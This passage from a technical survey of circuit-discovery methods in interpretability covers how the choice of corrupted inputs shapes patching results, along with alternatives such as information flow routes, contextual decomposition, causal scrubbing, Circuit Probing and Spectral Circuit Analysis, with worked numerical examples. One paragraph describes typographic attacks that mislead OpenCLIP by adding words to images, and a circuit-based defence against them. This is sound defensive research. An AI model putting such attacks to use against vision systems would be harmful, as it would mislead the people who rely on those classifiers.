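Token replacement missed one of the negative name movers because the metric was probability. The replacement leaves the original answer with an average probability of only 3%, so restoring a head that works against that answer can't lower the probability much further. Adding noise instead leaves it at 13%. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones leaves it at 0.05%, and neither negative name mover is then detectable by probability.

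Noise also disrupts the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the correct name. Token replacement swapped the names but kept this pattern. Under noise, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the steering heads brought back the whole logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. One early head that normally helps the model appeared to hurt it under noise.

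Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative and did not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. They recommended token replacement where suitable tokens exist. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effects of MLP blocks around layer 16, but token replacement did not. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave the more concentrated result.

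Li and Janson tried a third corruption on factual recall, replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no group of five attention layers at that position recovered more than 20.2% under noise. They trained a separate constant for each component to maximize its recovery, which partly explains the higher peak. The lower recovery elsewhere is more convincing, with groups centred on layers 15 to 23 averaging 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise.

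The circuit found also depends on which tokens are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the correct name and the first mention of the repeated name, instead of the repeated name's second mention, almost every technique they tried detected all three name movers. Changing these names reveals where the model processes their identities, whereas swapping the second mention leaves both names in place and changes only which one is correct.

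### What the two prompts share

Token replacement keeps each run natural, but a cross-class pair can only reveal activations that differ between its two prompts. In the Greater-Than task, the reference year determines how much they differ. For the clean prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model that spreads its probability evenly over all valid end years would have a probability difference, the task's metric, of 1.

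With 1701 as the corrupted start year, the valid endings run from 02 to 99. Of these 98 endings, 67 are above 32 and 31 are not, so the metric falls to $(67-31)/98\approx0.37$. With 1731, only one of the 68 valid endings is too early for the clean prompt, so the metric is still 0.97. Patching would then change the metric by only 0.03 in total, spread across all the components, although the model makes the same kind of comparison in every case.

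A component that only signals "the next number must be later" could have the same activation for 1701 and 1732, so patching would give it no score. Li and Janson describe the "01" prompts as making every ending equally valid. Ferrando and Voita (2024) disagree in *Information Flow Routes*, because "00" would still be too early after 1701 and the model still has to compare. This problem would not arise with 1700, since no two-digit ending is too early after it.

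Ferrando and Voita checked this by measuring how often each head contributes to GPT-2 small's prediction on a single prompt. The heads that mattered for ordinary start years mattered about as much for "01", but the known Greater-Than circuit heads mattered less for "00". The choice between two almost identical reference years therefore changes which heads stand out by contrast. This evidence about patching is indirect, because a head may contribute equally often on two prompts while carrying a different year on each, and patching would still detect that head.

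### Four ways to corrupt a protein

The choice of corrupted input doesn't always change the result this much. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) studies ESM-3, a language model that predicts hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Each sequence in the study contains a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with small differences. The model has to fill in a hidden amino acid in one copy and could retrieve the answer from the other, so the researchers corrupt that other copy.

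They compared circuits from four kinds of corruption:

- replacing every amino acid with the one that evolution most readily substitutes for it;
- replacing half of them with very unlikely substitutes;
- shuffling the order of the segment;
- hiding the whole segment.

All four corruptions reduced the model's accuracy by similar amounts, and by far more than corrupting an unrelated segment at the same distance did. Pomerants and colleagues then used integrated gradients to rank attention heads and MLP blocks, and kept enough of them to reach at least 85% faithfulness.

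Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits. The circuits found with other corruptions contained most of the same components, plus additional ones. One likely reason is that a similar amino acid shares much of the original's biochemistry, so components that represent the shared properties change little and receive low scores. But the smaller circuits remained faithful when the researchers evaluated them with the other corruptions, so many of the additional components may not be essential.

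The agreement extended to single neurons. Using shuffled segments, Pomerants and colleagues again identified 83.29% of the neurons they had found using similar substitutes, and 73.5% of those linked to biological concepts.

These results are much more consistent than those on IOI, probably because all four corruptions remove the match between the two copies, whereas Zhang and Nanda's corruptions of different names remove different information. Agreement between several corruptions is therefore good evidence only if they are meant to isolate the same behaviour. Benchmarks avoid the problem by fixing the choice of corruption. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that each input in MIB has a fixed counterfactual. This makes scores comparable, but they depend on that choice.

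### Vi-CD: removing an object from an image

Images have no obvious equivalent of swapping a name. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) introduces Vi-CD, which searches for circuits in vision transformers, models that divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Vi-CD makes the corrupted image by cutting out the object with a segmentation program and filling the hole with plausible background using an inpainting model.

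Vi-CD then deletes edges one at a time, like ACDC, and uses the score of the correct label to decide which to keep. To reduce computation, all attention heads in a layer share one input node, which cuts the number of edges by a factor of roughly the number of heads per layer. On ViT-B, a standard image classifier, Vi-CD's circuits kept near-perfect accuracy on their class with fewer than 10% of the edges. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy.

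The background is the same in both images, so edges that carry only background information show no difference and are left out of the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues intend this, because they want the circuit for the object. However, a classifier may also use the background, for example by treating water as evidence of a fish. The edges carrying that evidence would be missing from the circuit, but the corrupted run would still supply their signal during evaluation. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the circuit could recognise the class without that signal.

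Changing the pair of clean and corrupted inputs gives a circuit for a different behaviour. OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, often mislabels an image when someone adds a misleading word to it. Żukowska and colleagues used the image with the word as the clean input and the original image as the corrupted one to find a circuit for the model's response to the word. Suppressing the word's typical effect on activations along that circuit cut the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing the effect along random edges gave a much weaker defence.

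Żukowska and colleagues also compared circuits within and across classes, where a class is a set of images with the same label. They ran the search 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 images. Circuits for the same class had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, clearly higher than the similarity between circuits for different classes. Circuits for related classes overlapped more than those for unrelated classes. For example, the Pembroke corgi circuit shared more edges with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the revolver circuit.

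Within a class, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of runs. Edges from attention heads were the least stable, and using more images per run made the circuits more similar across runs. All runs used the same corruption method, so the sample of images and small differences in the search can change a circuit on their own.

### Information flow routes

Some methods, such as IBCircuit and Spectral Circuit Analysis (Zhang and colleagues, *Beyond Patching*), don't need paired inputs. Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes method needs only the activations from one unmodified run.

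Their method starts at the final residual stream and works backwards. At each node, the incoming vectors $z_1,\ldots,z_m$ add up to a vector $y$. An edge's importance is its share of the total proximity, where

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j,y)=\max\big(0,\ \|y\|_1-\|z_j-y\|_1\big),$$

and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The method keeps edges above a threshold and repeats the step at the nodes they come from. For attention, it treats each head's attention weights as fixed and counts what the head copies from each position as a separate contribution.

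If $y=(3,1)$ is the sum of $z_1=(3,0)$ and $z_2=(0,1)$, then $z_1$ has a proximity of $4-1=3$ and $z_2$ has a proximity of $4-3=1$, so their shares are 75% and 25%. The 4 in both calculations is $\|y\|_1$, the distance from $y$ to zero. Proximity therefore uses zero as its reference point and measures how much closer a contribution is to $y$ than a vector of zeros is. As a result, a component that adds the same large vector on every prompt can score highly, though it would never score highly under patching.

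The score also measures a contribution's share of the stream, not its effect on the answer. If only the second coordinate mattered for the choice between two names, $z_1$ would still receive 75%. This is a serious limitation for circuit discovery. The routes still contained most of the heads in the manual IOI circuit, but they also contained several heads outside it that were active on nearly every prompt.

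To separate these general heads from the task-specific ones, Ferrando and Voita compared the routes with those for prompts containing three different names. This comparison removed the general heads, including those that attend to the previous token. The method can therefore show which parts of the model a prompt uses without a corrupted input, but isolating the parts specific to the task requires one.

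The clearest advantage of Ferrando and Voita's method is speed. It found routes for 50 IOI prompts in five seconds, while ACDC took eight minutes. Because the method works on any text, they could also apply it to ordinary sentences in Llama 2.

### Contextual decomposition

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, split activations into two parts and follow both through the network. Their method, CD-T, begins at a head $s$ with

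$$\beta_s=a_x(s)-\mu(s),\qquad \gamma_s=\mu(s),$$

where $a_x(s)$ is the head's activation on prompt $x$ and $\mu(s)$ is a reference mean. The "relevant" part $\beta$ is the deviation from that mean, and the "irrelevant" part $\gamma$ is the mean itself.

CD-T splits each activation into a relevant part and an irrelevant part. At a linear layer, it multiplies both parts by the weights and divides the constant term between them in proportion to their size. Attention is harder because it multiplies queries by keys, and CD-T counts only the product of the two relevant parts as relevant. For example, suppose a key of 3 has a relevant part of 1 and an irrelevant part of 2, and a query of 4 has a relevant part of 1 and an irrelevant part of 3. Their product is 12, and CD-T counts 1 of it as relevant and 11 as irrelevant. Replacing the key and query with their reference values, 2 and 3, would change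 the product from 12 to 6, an effect of 6. The two parts always add up exactly to the real activation, but the rule for dividing it is a convention.

Like path patching, the search works backwards from the output. It selects the heads with the largest relevant contribution to the output, then the earlier heads that contribute most to those, and prunes heads that the circuit doesn't need. Between internal heads, relevance is the size of $\beta$ divided by the size of $\gamma$ at the receiving head. This ratio has no sign, so the search also finds heads that oppose the answer.

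Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on IOI, Greater-Than and Python docstring completion. On average, CD-T ranked a head from the manual circuit above one outside it about 97% of the time. Its search took seconds, while ACDC often took hours. CD-T's circuits reached the full model's performance with fewer heads than EAP's, but the manual circuits outperformed both at the same size.

In these tests, CD-T's reference means come from specially designed prompts, although Hsu and colleagues say the method needs no manually crafted examples. They averaged activations over prompts with three random names for IOI, prompts with random variable names for docstrings, and 100 prompts with impossible dates for Greater-Than. CD-T therefore needs a distribution that lacks the behaviour, though not a matched partner for each prompt.

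Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, remove that requirement to study ordinary text. Their main task is judging the sentiment of Indonesian sentences, which have no natural corrupted versions. They calculate the mean $\mu$ from the task's own sentences, using equal numbers from each label. If most of the sentences were positive, the mean would shift towards the positive label and part of that label's signal would count as background.

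They also give relevance a sign. Let $w_y$ be the vector that the model uses to convert its final residual stream into the logit for label $y$. For the correct label $c$ and a set $O$ of other labels, the task direction and the score of a contribution $\beta$ are

$$v=w_c-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{y\in O}w_y,\qquad R=\frac{\beta\cdot v}{\|v\|}.$$

A positive score means that the contribution supports the correct label, and a negative score means that it opposes it.

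In Llama-3.2-1B, the resulting circuits had an average of 63 of the model's 512 heads. With all other heads set to their means, the model kept 81% of its accuracy on Indonesian, compared with 39% to 43% for control sets of the same size. Setting the circuit's own heads to their means cut accuracy by 53%, compared with 2% to 14% for the controls. In the 3B model, ablating the circuit cut accuracy by 54%, but ablating the heads with the lowest scores also cut it by 31%, so a low score in that model doesn't mean that a head is unimportant.

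The method that Nur'aini and colleagues call counterfactual-free still uses the average sentence in the task as its reference point. The relevant part is therefore zero for a head that does the same thing for every sentence, such as preparing the model to answer with a sentiment label.

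## Finding what inputs of the same class have in common

Patching and many of its alternatives miss components that do the same thing on every prompt, even when those components are essential. Comparing inputs of the same class seems like a natural way to find them. A four-unit network shows what this comparison can find and what else is needed.

### A four-unit example

Suppose a network sorts inputs into class 0 and class 1. It computes the score $h_1+h_2$ and outputs "class 1" if the score is above 1.5. Its four units behave as follows:

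- $h_1$ is 1 on inputs of class 1 and 0 on inputs of class 0.
- $h_2$ is always 1.
- $h_3$ is 1 on some inputs of each class and 0 on others, and has no weight in the score.
- $h_4$ is always 1 and has no weight in the score.

The score is therefore 2 on class 1 and 1 on class 0. The table shows the results of four tests on each unit for inputs of class 1. The slope is the rate at which the score changes with the unit's value.

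| Unit | Change in score after a cross-class patch | Change in score after a same-class swap | Constant within class 1? | Slope of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| $h_3$ | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| $h_4$ | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |

The cross-class patch finds $h_1$ but misses $h_2$, even though removing $h_2$ would lower the score on class 1 to 1 and make the network misclassify every input of that class. Swapping activations between two class 1 inputs finds nothing, because the only unit that differs between them, $h_3$, has no weight. Keeping every unit that is constant within the class finds $h_1$ and $h_2$ but also the useless $h_4$. Combining this consistency test with a measure of each unit's effect on the output selects only $h_1$ and $h_2$.

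The slope alone would have been enough here. The consistency test matters when a unit affects the score but varies within the class. If $h_3$ had a weight of 0.1, it would move the score on some inputs of class 1 and not on others, without ever changing the answer. The consistency test would then exclude $h_3$, which the slope alone would include.

The measure of effect also needs a reference from outside the class. Replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their averages over class 1 changes nothing, but replacing them with zero or computing a gradient reveals their effect. Even then, inputs of class 0 are needed to distinguish $h_1$, which responds to the class, from $h_2$, which is always on.

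Whether $h_2$ belongs in the circuit depends on how researchers set the values of components outside the circuit. If $h_2$ takes its value from an input of class 0, a circuit containing only $h_1$ has a score of 2 on class 1 and looks perfectly faithful. If $h_2$ is set to zero, the score is 1 and the circuit fails.

The failure of the same-class swap matters in practice because software can now generate prompt pairs automatically, and not all of them suit patching. The CircuitKIT library, for example, can alter a prompt in ten ways. Some change the answer, such as swapping one named person for another, while others preserve it, such as paraphrasing the prompt or inserting an irrelevant sentence. Seth and colleagues note that answer-preserving pairs carry no discriminating signal for attribution patching, so CircuitKIT warns users who try to discover a circuit with them or, in a stricter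 mode, stops with an error. It uses these pairs only to check whether a finished circuit still works when the wording changes.

### Causal scrubbing

A same-class swap that changes nothing can't rank components, but it can support a claim that two inputs are equivalent to some part of the network. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built causal scrubbing on this idea in 2022. The method tests a hypothesis about a circuit that a researcher already has:

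1. State which components matter and what feature of the input each one represents.
2. Choose an input. For each component that matters, draw another input on which the supposed feature has the same value, and use the component's activation from there.
3. For components that supposedly don't matter, take activations from any input.
4. Apply the same rule to the components that feed the ones already replaced, and continue back to the input.
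5. Repeat with many random draws and compare the network's performance with its normal performance.

If the hypothesis is right, performance should hardly change. The class depends on the feature, so it can differ between components. In IOI, a researcher might claim that one head represents only whether the repeated name came first or second. That head's activation could then come from any prompt with the same order, even one with different names.

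In the four-unit example, suppose a researcher claims that $h_3$ represents the class and that the other units don't matter. Scrubbing then takes $h_1$ from a random input. If the two classes are equally common, $h_1$ has the wrong value half the time and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, which refutes the claim. If the researcher instead claims that only $h_1$ matters, scrubbing takes $h_2$ from a random input, where it is still 1, and accuracy stays at 100%. Causal scrubbing, like patching, therefore can't show that a unit matters if the unit never varies.

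A hypothesis can also pass because it permits too few swaps. If a researcher claims that every component represents the exact identity of the input, the only permitted swap replaces each activation with itself, so performance can't change. A pass is stronger evidence when many different inputs are equivalent under the hypothesis. The researcher also has to propose the components and their features in advance, which is the hard part of discovery.

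### Circuit Probing

Circuit Probing searches for such a component by training a mask. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) starts with a variable that the model might compute while producing its answer, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Inputs with the same value of that variable form a class.

The mask covers the neurons of one attention or MLP block while the weights stay frozen. Let $v_i$ be the masked block's output on input $i$, usually at the last token, and let $y_i$ be that input's class. For a batch of $b$ inputs, training minimises a soft nearest-neighbours loss plus a penalty on the size of the mask:

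$$-\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{s(v_i,v_j)}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{s(v_i,v_k)}}+\lambda\sum_n m_n.$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity of two outputs, $m_n$ is the mask value for neuron $n$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction compares an input's similarity to its own class with its similarity to all the other inputs. In a batch with two singular and two plural subjects, every fraction is $1/3$ if all four outputs point in the same direction. If the singular outputs point one way and the plural outputs the opposite way, every fraction rises to $e/(e+2e^{-1})\approx0.79$, so the loss falls.

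The loss therefore pulls outputs of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Without the push, a constant block output would be ideal, and the mask could keep only units like $h_4$. The push also works against keeping units like $h_2$, because an output component that both classes share makes them more alike. Circuit Probing is only partly a same-class method, because it looks for neurons that respond to the difference between classes but not to differences within each class.

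Lepori and colleagues train the mask using sigmoid gates $\sigma(\beta r_n)$, where $r_n$ is a trainable number for each neuron. They raise $\beta$ after every epoch until the gates are almost exactly 0 or 1. To check the result, they store one random output vector for each class and test whether the outputs for new inputs are closest to the vector of their own class. They also remove the selected neurons and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

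The first experiments used one-layer transformers trained on modular arithmetic, where the possible algorithms are easy to list. A model that computes $a^2-b^2$ modulo 113 could square both numbers and subtract, or multiply $a+b$ by $a-b$. Circuit Probing classified inputs by $a^2$ and by $-b^2$ with 99% accuracy, but by $a+b$ and by $a-b$ with 1% accuracy, and it returned an empty mask for the last two. Removing the circuit for $a^2$ cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 0.8%. However, this circuit contained 53% of the parameters, so the drop alone doesn't show that the circuit was specific to $a^2$.

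Another model learned two tasks that both need $a$ modulo 29. Task 1 also needs $b$ modulo 31, and task 2 needs $c$ modulo 23. The table gives the model's accuracy after Lepori and colleagues removed the circuit for each variable.

| Circuit removed | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variable, found using task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Shared variable, found using task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
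| Variable needed only for task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Variable needed only for task 2 | 48% | 4.8% |

The model seems to reuse one computation for the shared variable and to keep the other two variables partly separate. The separation is far from complete, since removing a variable that a task doesn't need still reduced accuracy on that task by at least half. The two task-specific circuits differed in only one weight matrix, so the experiment removed weights only from that matrix.

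A third model learned $a^2+b$ modulo 113, which requires $a^2$ but not $b^2$. Ordinary probes (classifiers trained on the model's activations) recovered both squares perfectly, because each square is determined by its input number. Circuit Probing scored only 55% on $b^2$, close to its chance level of 50%. Its accuracy on $a^2$ rose gradually during training and passed 90% before the model began to generalise rapidly to new inputs. Yet removing the supposed circuit for $b^2$ also destroyed the model's performance. Neurons should therefore be identified as a circuit for a variable only if the variable can be decoded from them and removing them damages performance.

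The same distinction appears in GPT-2 small, which nobody trained for the experiment. Lepori and colleagues trained masks on 2,000 sentence openings such as "the keys to the cabinet", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are". Most attention blocks could separate singular from plural subjects. But removing the circuit clearly hurt agreement only in the attention block of layer 6, where removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not. Removing it also hurt agreement in sentences with two distracting nouns, although the masks were trained on sentences with only one. The same block mattered for choosing between "themselves" and "himself" or "herself". In GPT-2 medium, the method again found a circuit for these pronouns but none for subject–verb agreement.

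A researcher still has to guess the variable and label every input with it. The method also searches one block at a time and doesn't show how several circuits within a block combine their outputs. In a realistic model, failing to find a circuit is weak evidence that none exists, since the computation may be spread over several blocks.

### Spectral Circuit Analysis

In *Beyond Patching* (2026), Zhang and colleagues propose Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which needs no hypothesis about intermediate variables. It compares inputs at two levels: paraphrases of one prompt, which share the same answer, and different prompts from one task, which share only the required behaviour. SCA looks for parts of the network whose weight gradients have common directions across these inputs.

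The units are attention heads and the two weight matrices of each MLP. For a head, SCA uses the value matrix, which reads from the residual stream, and the output matrix, which writes to it. GPT-2 small has 168 such units. SCA groups them into 24 blocks, two per layer, with the attention heads in one and the MLP matrices in the other. It then proceeds in four steps.

First, it averages the gradient of the task loss $\mathcal L$ over the $M$ paraphrases $x_{i,j}$ of each prompt:

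$$\bar g_i=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(x_{i,j}).$$

Here $\theta$ contains the network's weights. Averaging should cancel the effects of wording and leave what the paraphrases share.

Second, it takes the part of each average that belongs to block $k$ and applies a singular value decomposition to these vectors. The decomposition returns perpendicular directions $u_1,u_2,\ldots$ in order of how much of the gradients they account for, as measured by the squares of the singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\ldots$. SCA keeps the first $\rho_k$ directions, where $\rho_k$ is the smallest number that satisfies

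$$\frac{\sum_{j\le\rho_k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}\ge0.95.$$

Third, it measures whether the gradients of the $N$ prompts point the same way in that block:

$$\mathrm{cons}(k)=\left\|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\bar g_i^{(k)}}{\|\bar g_i^{(k)}\|}\right\|.$$

This consistency is 1 if all the gradients have the same direction and close to 0 if they cancel.

Fourth, it scores unit $u$ by multiplying its block's consistency by the unit's share of the kept directions:

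$$I(u)=\mathrm{cons}(k)\cdot\frac{1}{d_u}\big\|U_k[u]\big\|_F^2.$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the kept directions, $U_k[u]$ contains the rows for the unit's own $d_u$ weights, and the squared norm sums the squares of those entries. Dividing by $d_u$ prevents large matrices from scoring highly just because of their size.

For example, suppose a block has two units with one weight each, and two prompts give gradients $(5,1)$ and $(5,-1)$. The gradients are equal for the first weight and opposite for the second. The direction of the first weight accounts for 50/52, or 96%, of the total, so SCA keeps only that direction. The consistency is 0.98, and the units score 0.98 and 0. If the gradients were $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, the first direction would account for only 90%, so SCA would keep both directions and give both units a score of 0.95. The singular values determine which directions SCA keeps,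 but all the kept directions count equally.

SCA uses gradients to measure effects on the output, but weight gradients can mislead. In the four-unit example, the score is $w_1h_1+w_2h_2+w_3h_3+w_4h_4$, with weights 1, 1, 0 and 0. Its gradient with respect to the weights is $(h_1,h_2,h_3,h_4)$, which is $(1,1,h_3,1)$ on class 1. Although $h_4$ has no effect on the score, its weight gets the same gradient as the weight on $h_2$, because raising it from zero would raise the score. The weights that produce $h_4$, however, have a gradient of zero. SCA combines both kinds of weight in each head, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

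Zhang and colleagues tested SCA on 12 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and five paraphrases of each. They ranked the attention heads, patched the top $K$ and calculated

$$r(K)=\frac{Y(K)-Y(\text{all})}{Y(0)-Y(\text{all})},$$

where $Y(K)$ is the task metric after patching $K$ heads. The value starts at 1 and reaches 0 when all heads are patched, so a faster drop means a better ranking. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of patching. Its formula restores clean activations in a corrupted run, while its description of the results inserts corrupted activations. The table compares SCA's rankings in GPT-2 small with those of EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG with KL divergence.

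| Task | SCA compared with the EAP methods |
|---|---|
| Colours of objects, country of a capital city, gender bias, agreement across a relative clause | Better than all three within the top ten heads |
| IOI, Greater-Than, a person's country, two other agreement tasks | About equal |
| Gendered pronouns, Greater-Than with prices, a person's profession | Needs 20 to 40 heads to reach $r\approx0.2$, compared with 5 to 15 for the EAP-IG methods |

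In Pythia-160M, SCA performed comparably to the EAP methods on only six of the 12 tasks. It did worse on gender bias, pronouns and professions. On the two Greater-Than tasks, the evaluation was unstable for every method because patching all the heads barely changed the metric, which left $r(K)$ with a denominator near zero.

SCA did less well at recovering the 26 heads of the manual IOI circuit. Its average precision, which is higher when these heads appear early in the ranking, was 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods and about 0.18 for a random order. In the main result, all of its top ten heads belonged to the manual circuit, while in a separate test over three random seeds, an average of 93% did. SCA ranked the name movers higher than EAP-IG did, at an average position of 2.3 instead of 6.3. It did worse further down the list, where the EAP methods found heads that detect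 the repeated name. Wang and colleagues used patching to find the manual circuit, which may explain part of this gap.

Consistency alone isn't enough to rank units well. Ranking them only by the consistency of their gradient directions did no better than a random order on most tasks in GPT-2 small, and sometimes did worse. Ranking them only by the size of the same gradients also fell short of SCA. Zhang and colleagues attribute SCA's advantage to the shared directions that the decomposition finds. The advantage could instead come from the way SCA divides credit within each layer. The ranking by size compares raw gradients across layers, and these tend to be larger in early layers. Ranking by size within each layer would help distinguish the two explanations.

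Increasing the number of paraphrases per prompt from 2 to 15 did not improve the recovery of the IOI circuit. Average precision fell from 0.68 to 0.65, and the share of correct heads in the top ten fell from 97% to 87%. The small change suggests that the ranking is stable, but the test never used just one wording per prompt, so it is uncertain whether paraphrases help at all.

SCA doesn't need corrupted prompts to discover circuits, but researchers still need them to evaluate its rankings by patching. They also have to specify wrong answers, because SCA's loss is a logit or probability difference. Paraphrases need careful design, so Zhang and colleagues had the language model Claude draft templates, then checked that each one kept the final token and contained no words that gave away the answer. SCA also needs a lot of memory because it stores a full weight gradient for every prompt, which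 took about 50 GB for GPT-2 small. At the same precision, the averaged gradients of 100 prompts would take 3.2 terabytes in a model with 8 billion parameters.

Comparing prompts from one task can't show which units are specific to it, just as class 1 alone couldn't separate $h_1$ from $h_2$. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare each unit's directions across tasks. If $U_u^s$ and $U_u^t$ contain the unit's $\rho_s$ and $\rho_t$ directions for tasks $s$ and $t$, their overlap is

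$$\frac{\|(U_u^s)^\top U_u^t\|_F^2}{\min(\rho_s,\rho_t)}.$$

The overlap equals 1 when one set of directions contains the other and 0 when the two are perpendicular. Units with high scores and high overlap on most tasks count as universal, while others belong to a family of related tasks or to a single task.

In GPT-2 small, nine heads in the first three layers counted as universal. When Zhang and colleagues projected the residual stream onto these heads' directions, performance improved on all 12 tasks. Of the seven heads labelled specific to IOI, six belong to the manual circuit. The evidence from Pythia-160M is much weaker, since the supposedly universal heads had almost no statistically significant effects and the heads labelled specific to IOI had no noticeable effect even on IOI. The boundary of the universal group is also somewhat arbitrary, because changing its threshold by 20% relabelled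 up to 36 of the 168 units.

### Directed simplicial complexes

The methods described so far score components one at a time or train a mask over them. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) uses inputs of one class to record how groups of neurons depend on each other. The result is a directed simplicial complex, which generalises a graph by allowing links from a group of neurons $P$ to a target neuron $q$ as well as edges from one neuron to another. The complex can include a link only if it also includes all the smaller links within it. A link among $n$ neurons has dimension $n-1$.

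To test a link, Bleher suppresses the neurons in $P$ by moving the input, without overwriting any activation. Every state along the way therefore comes from a real input, which avoids the unnatural combinations that ordinary ablation can produce. If $m$ neurons in $P$ are active, the input $x$ moves according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=J^{+}u,\qquad u=-\frac{1}{\sqrt m}(1,\ldots,1).$$

$J$ contains the derivatives of the active neurons with respect to the input, and its pseudoinverse $J^+$ gives the smallest movement that lowers them all at the same rate, if such a movement exists. The construction runs as follows:

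1. Collect 128 inputs that the network clearly assigns to one class.
2. Move each input until the neurons in $P$ reach zero.
3. Use a statistical test to check whether the activation of $q$ changes by more than a small margin across the inputs.
4. If it does, add the link from $P$ to $q$ and record how much of the activation in $P$ had to disappear before the effect became detectable.
5. Extend the accepted links by one neuron and repeat.

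Bleher tested the method on tiny networks that sort points $(x,y)$ into the four quadrants of the plane. One handcrafted network has four neurons that detect $x>0$, $x<0$, $y<0$ and $y>0$, followed by one neuron for each quadrant. On points in the upper right quadrant, three neurons matter most: $n_1=x$, $n_4=y$ and $n_5=x+y$. Suppressing $n_1$ moves each point left towards the line $x=0$, so $n_5$ also drops. The complex includes the expected edges from $n_1$ and $n_4$ to $n_5$, and the effect is detectable after less than 1% of the suppression.

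The complex also includes edges from $n_5$ back to $n_1$ and $n_4$, although the network has no connections in that direction. These edges arise because no input can switch off $n_5$ without also lowering $x$ and $y$. Unlike an edge in a circuit, an edge in the complex therefore doesn't mean that one neuron feeds another. The complex also misses the most obvious group effect in the network, which is that $n_5$ combines $n_1$ and $n_4$ like an AND gate. The method never tests their joint link to $n_5$, because $x$ and $y$ vary independently and there is no edge between $n_1$ and $n_4$.

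The method starts with inputs from one class but doesn't stay within that class. Suppressing $n_1$ pushes a point towards the upper left quadrant and eventually activates that quadrant's neuron, which adds another edge. The procedure in effect computes its own corrupted inputs, so a researcher doesn't have to write them. It can't detect a unit like $h_2$ in the four-unit example, because moving the input never changes a unit that is always 1.

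A direct comparison with ACDC, EAP and two versions of EAP-IG shows that the choice of inputs affects which connections a method finds. The circuit methods used points from other quadrants as corrupted inputs. Bleher considered only the edges of each complex that a circuit could also contain, which were 33% to 50% of the total. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the circuit method kept all of these edges. But the circuit methods also kept 103 connections that the complexes lacked, and 68 of these started from neurons that were inactive on every input of the class. An inactive neuron can't be suppressed, so it has no outgoing edges in the complex. Patching can still find connections from it because it may be active on the corrupted input.

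The results from trained networks are harder to interpret. Their complexes were larger than those of the handcrafted networks and reached dimension four, which might suggest that training produced complicated group interactions. To test this, Bleher built complexes for randomly initialised networks on the same inputs. The table shows the number of elements in each complex, including its eight individual neurons, for one of the two architectures.

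| Quadrant | Trained network | Untrained networks, three random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Upper right | 24 | 48, 100, 10 |
| Upper left | 220 | 370, 419, 8 |
| Lower left | 132 | 62, 38, 20 |
| Lower right | 38 | 10, 27, 58 |

In one architecture, five of the twelve untrained complexes are larger than the trained complex for the same quadrant. In the other, all twelve are smaller, but the largest has 327 elements, compared with 346 in its trained counterpart. A large complex is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything. The links between groups don't establish interactions, because the test only checks whether suppressing a group has an effect, and one member could cause all of that effect.

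The number of possible links grows so quickly that Bleher could apply the full method only to networks with seven or eight hidden neurons. In these networks, the result depended heavily on whether the inputs shared a class. For the handcrafted network with separate detectors, inputs from any one quadrant gave a complex with ten edges, while a random mixture of points from all four quadrants gave none, because each link held for too few of the points to pass the test.

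## Finding different mechanisms within one class

When Bleher mixed points from all four quadrants, the resulting complex was empty, which made the mixing easy to notice. Mixing is harder to notice with methods that average each component's score over a dataset, because they return one normal-looking circuit even when the network handles the inputs in different ways.

### How averaging merges mechanisms

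Suppose the score for the correct answer is the sum of the outputs of two heads, $a$ and $b$. Half of the inputs rely on $a$ and the other half on $b$. The table gives the effect of noising each head.

| Inputs | Effect of $a$ | Effect of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A network in which both heads contribute 0.5 on every input has the same averages, so the averages can't distinguish two mechanisms from one mechanism with two parts. A circuit containing both heads is perfectly faithful in either case. Averaging also distorts the ranking of heads. A third head that contributes 0.6 on every input would rank above $a$ and $b$, although $a$ matters more in group 1 and $b$ in group 2. If group 2 made up only a tenth of the data, the average for $b$ would be 0.1, and a small circuit might leave $b$ out.

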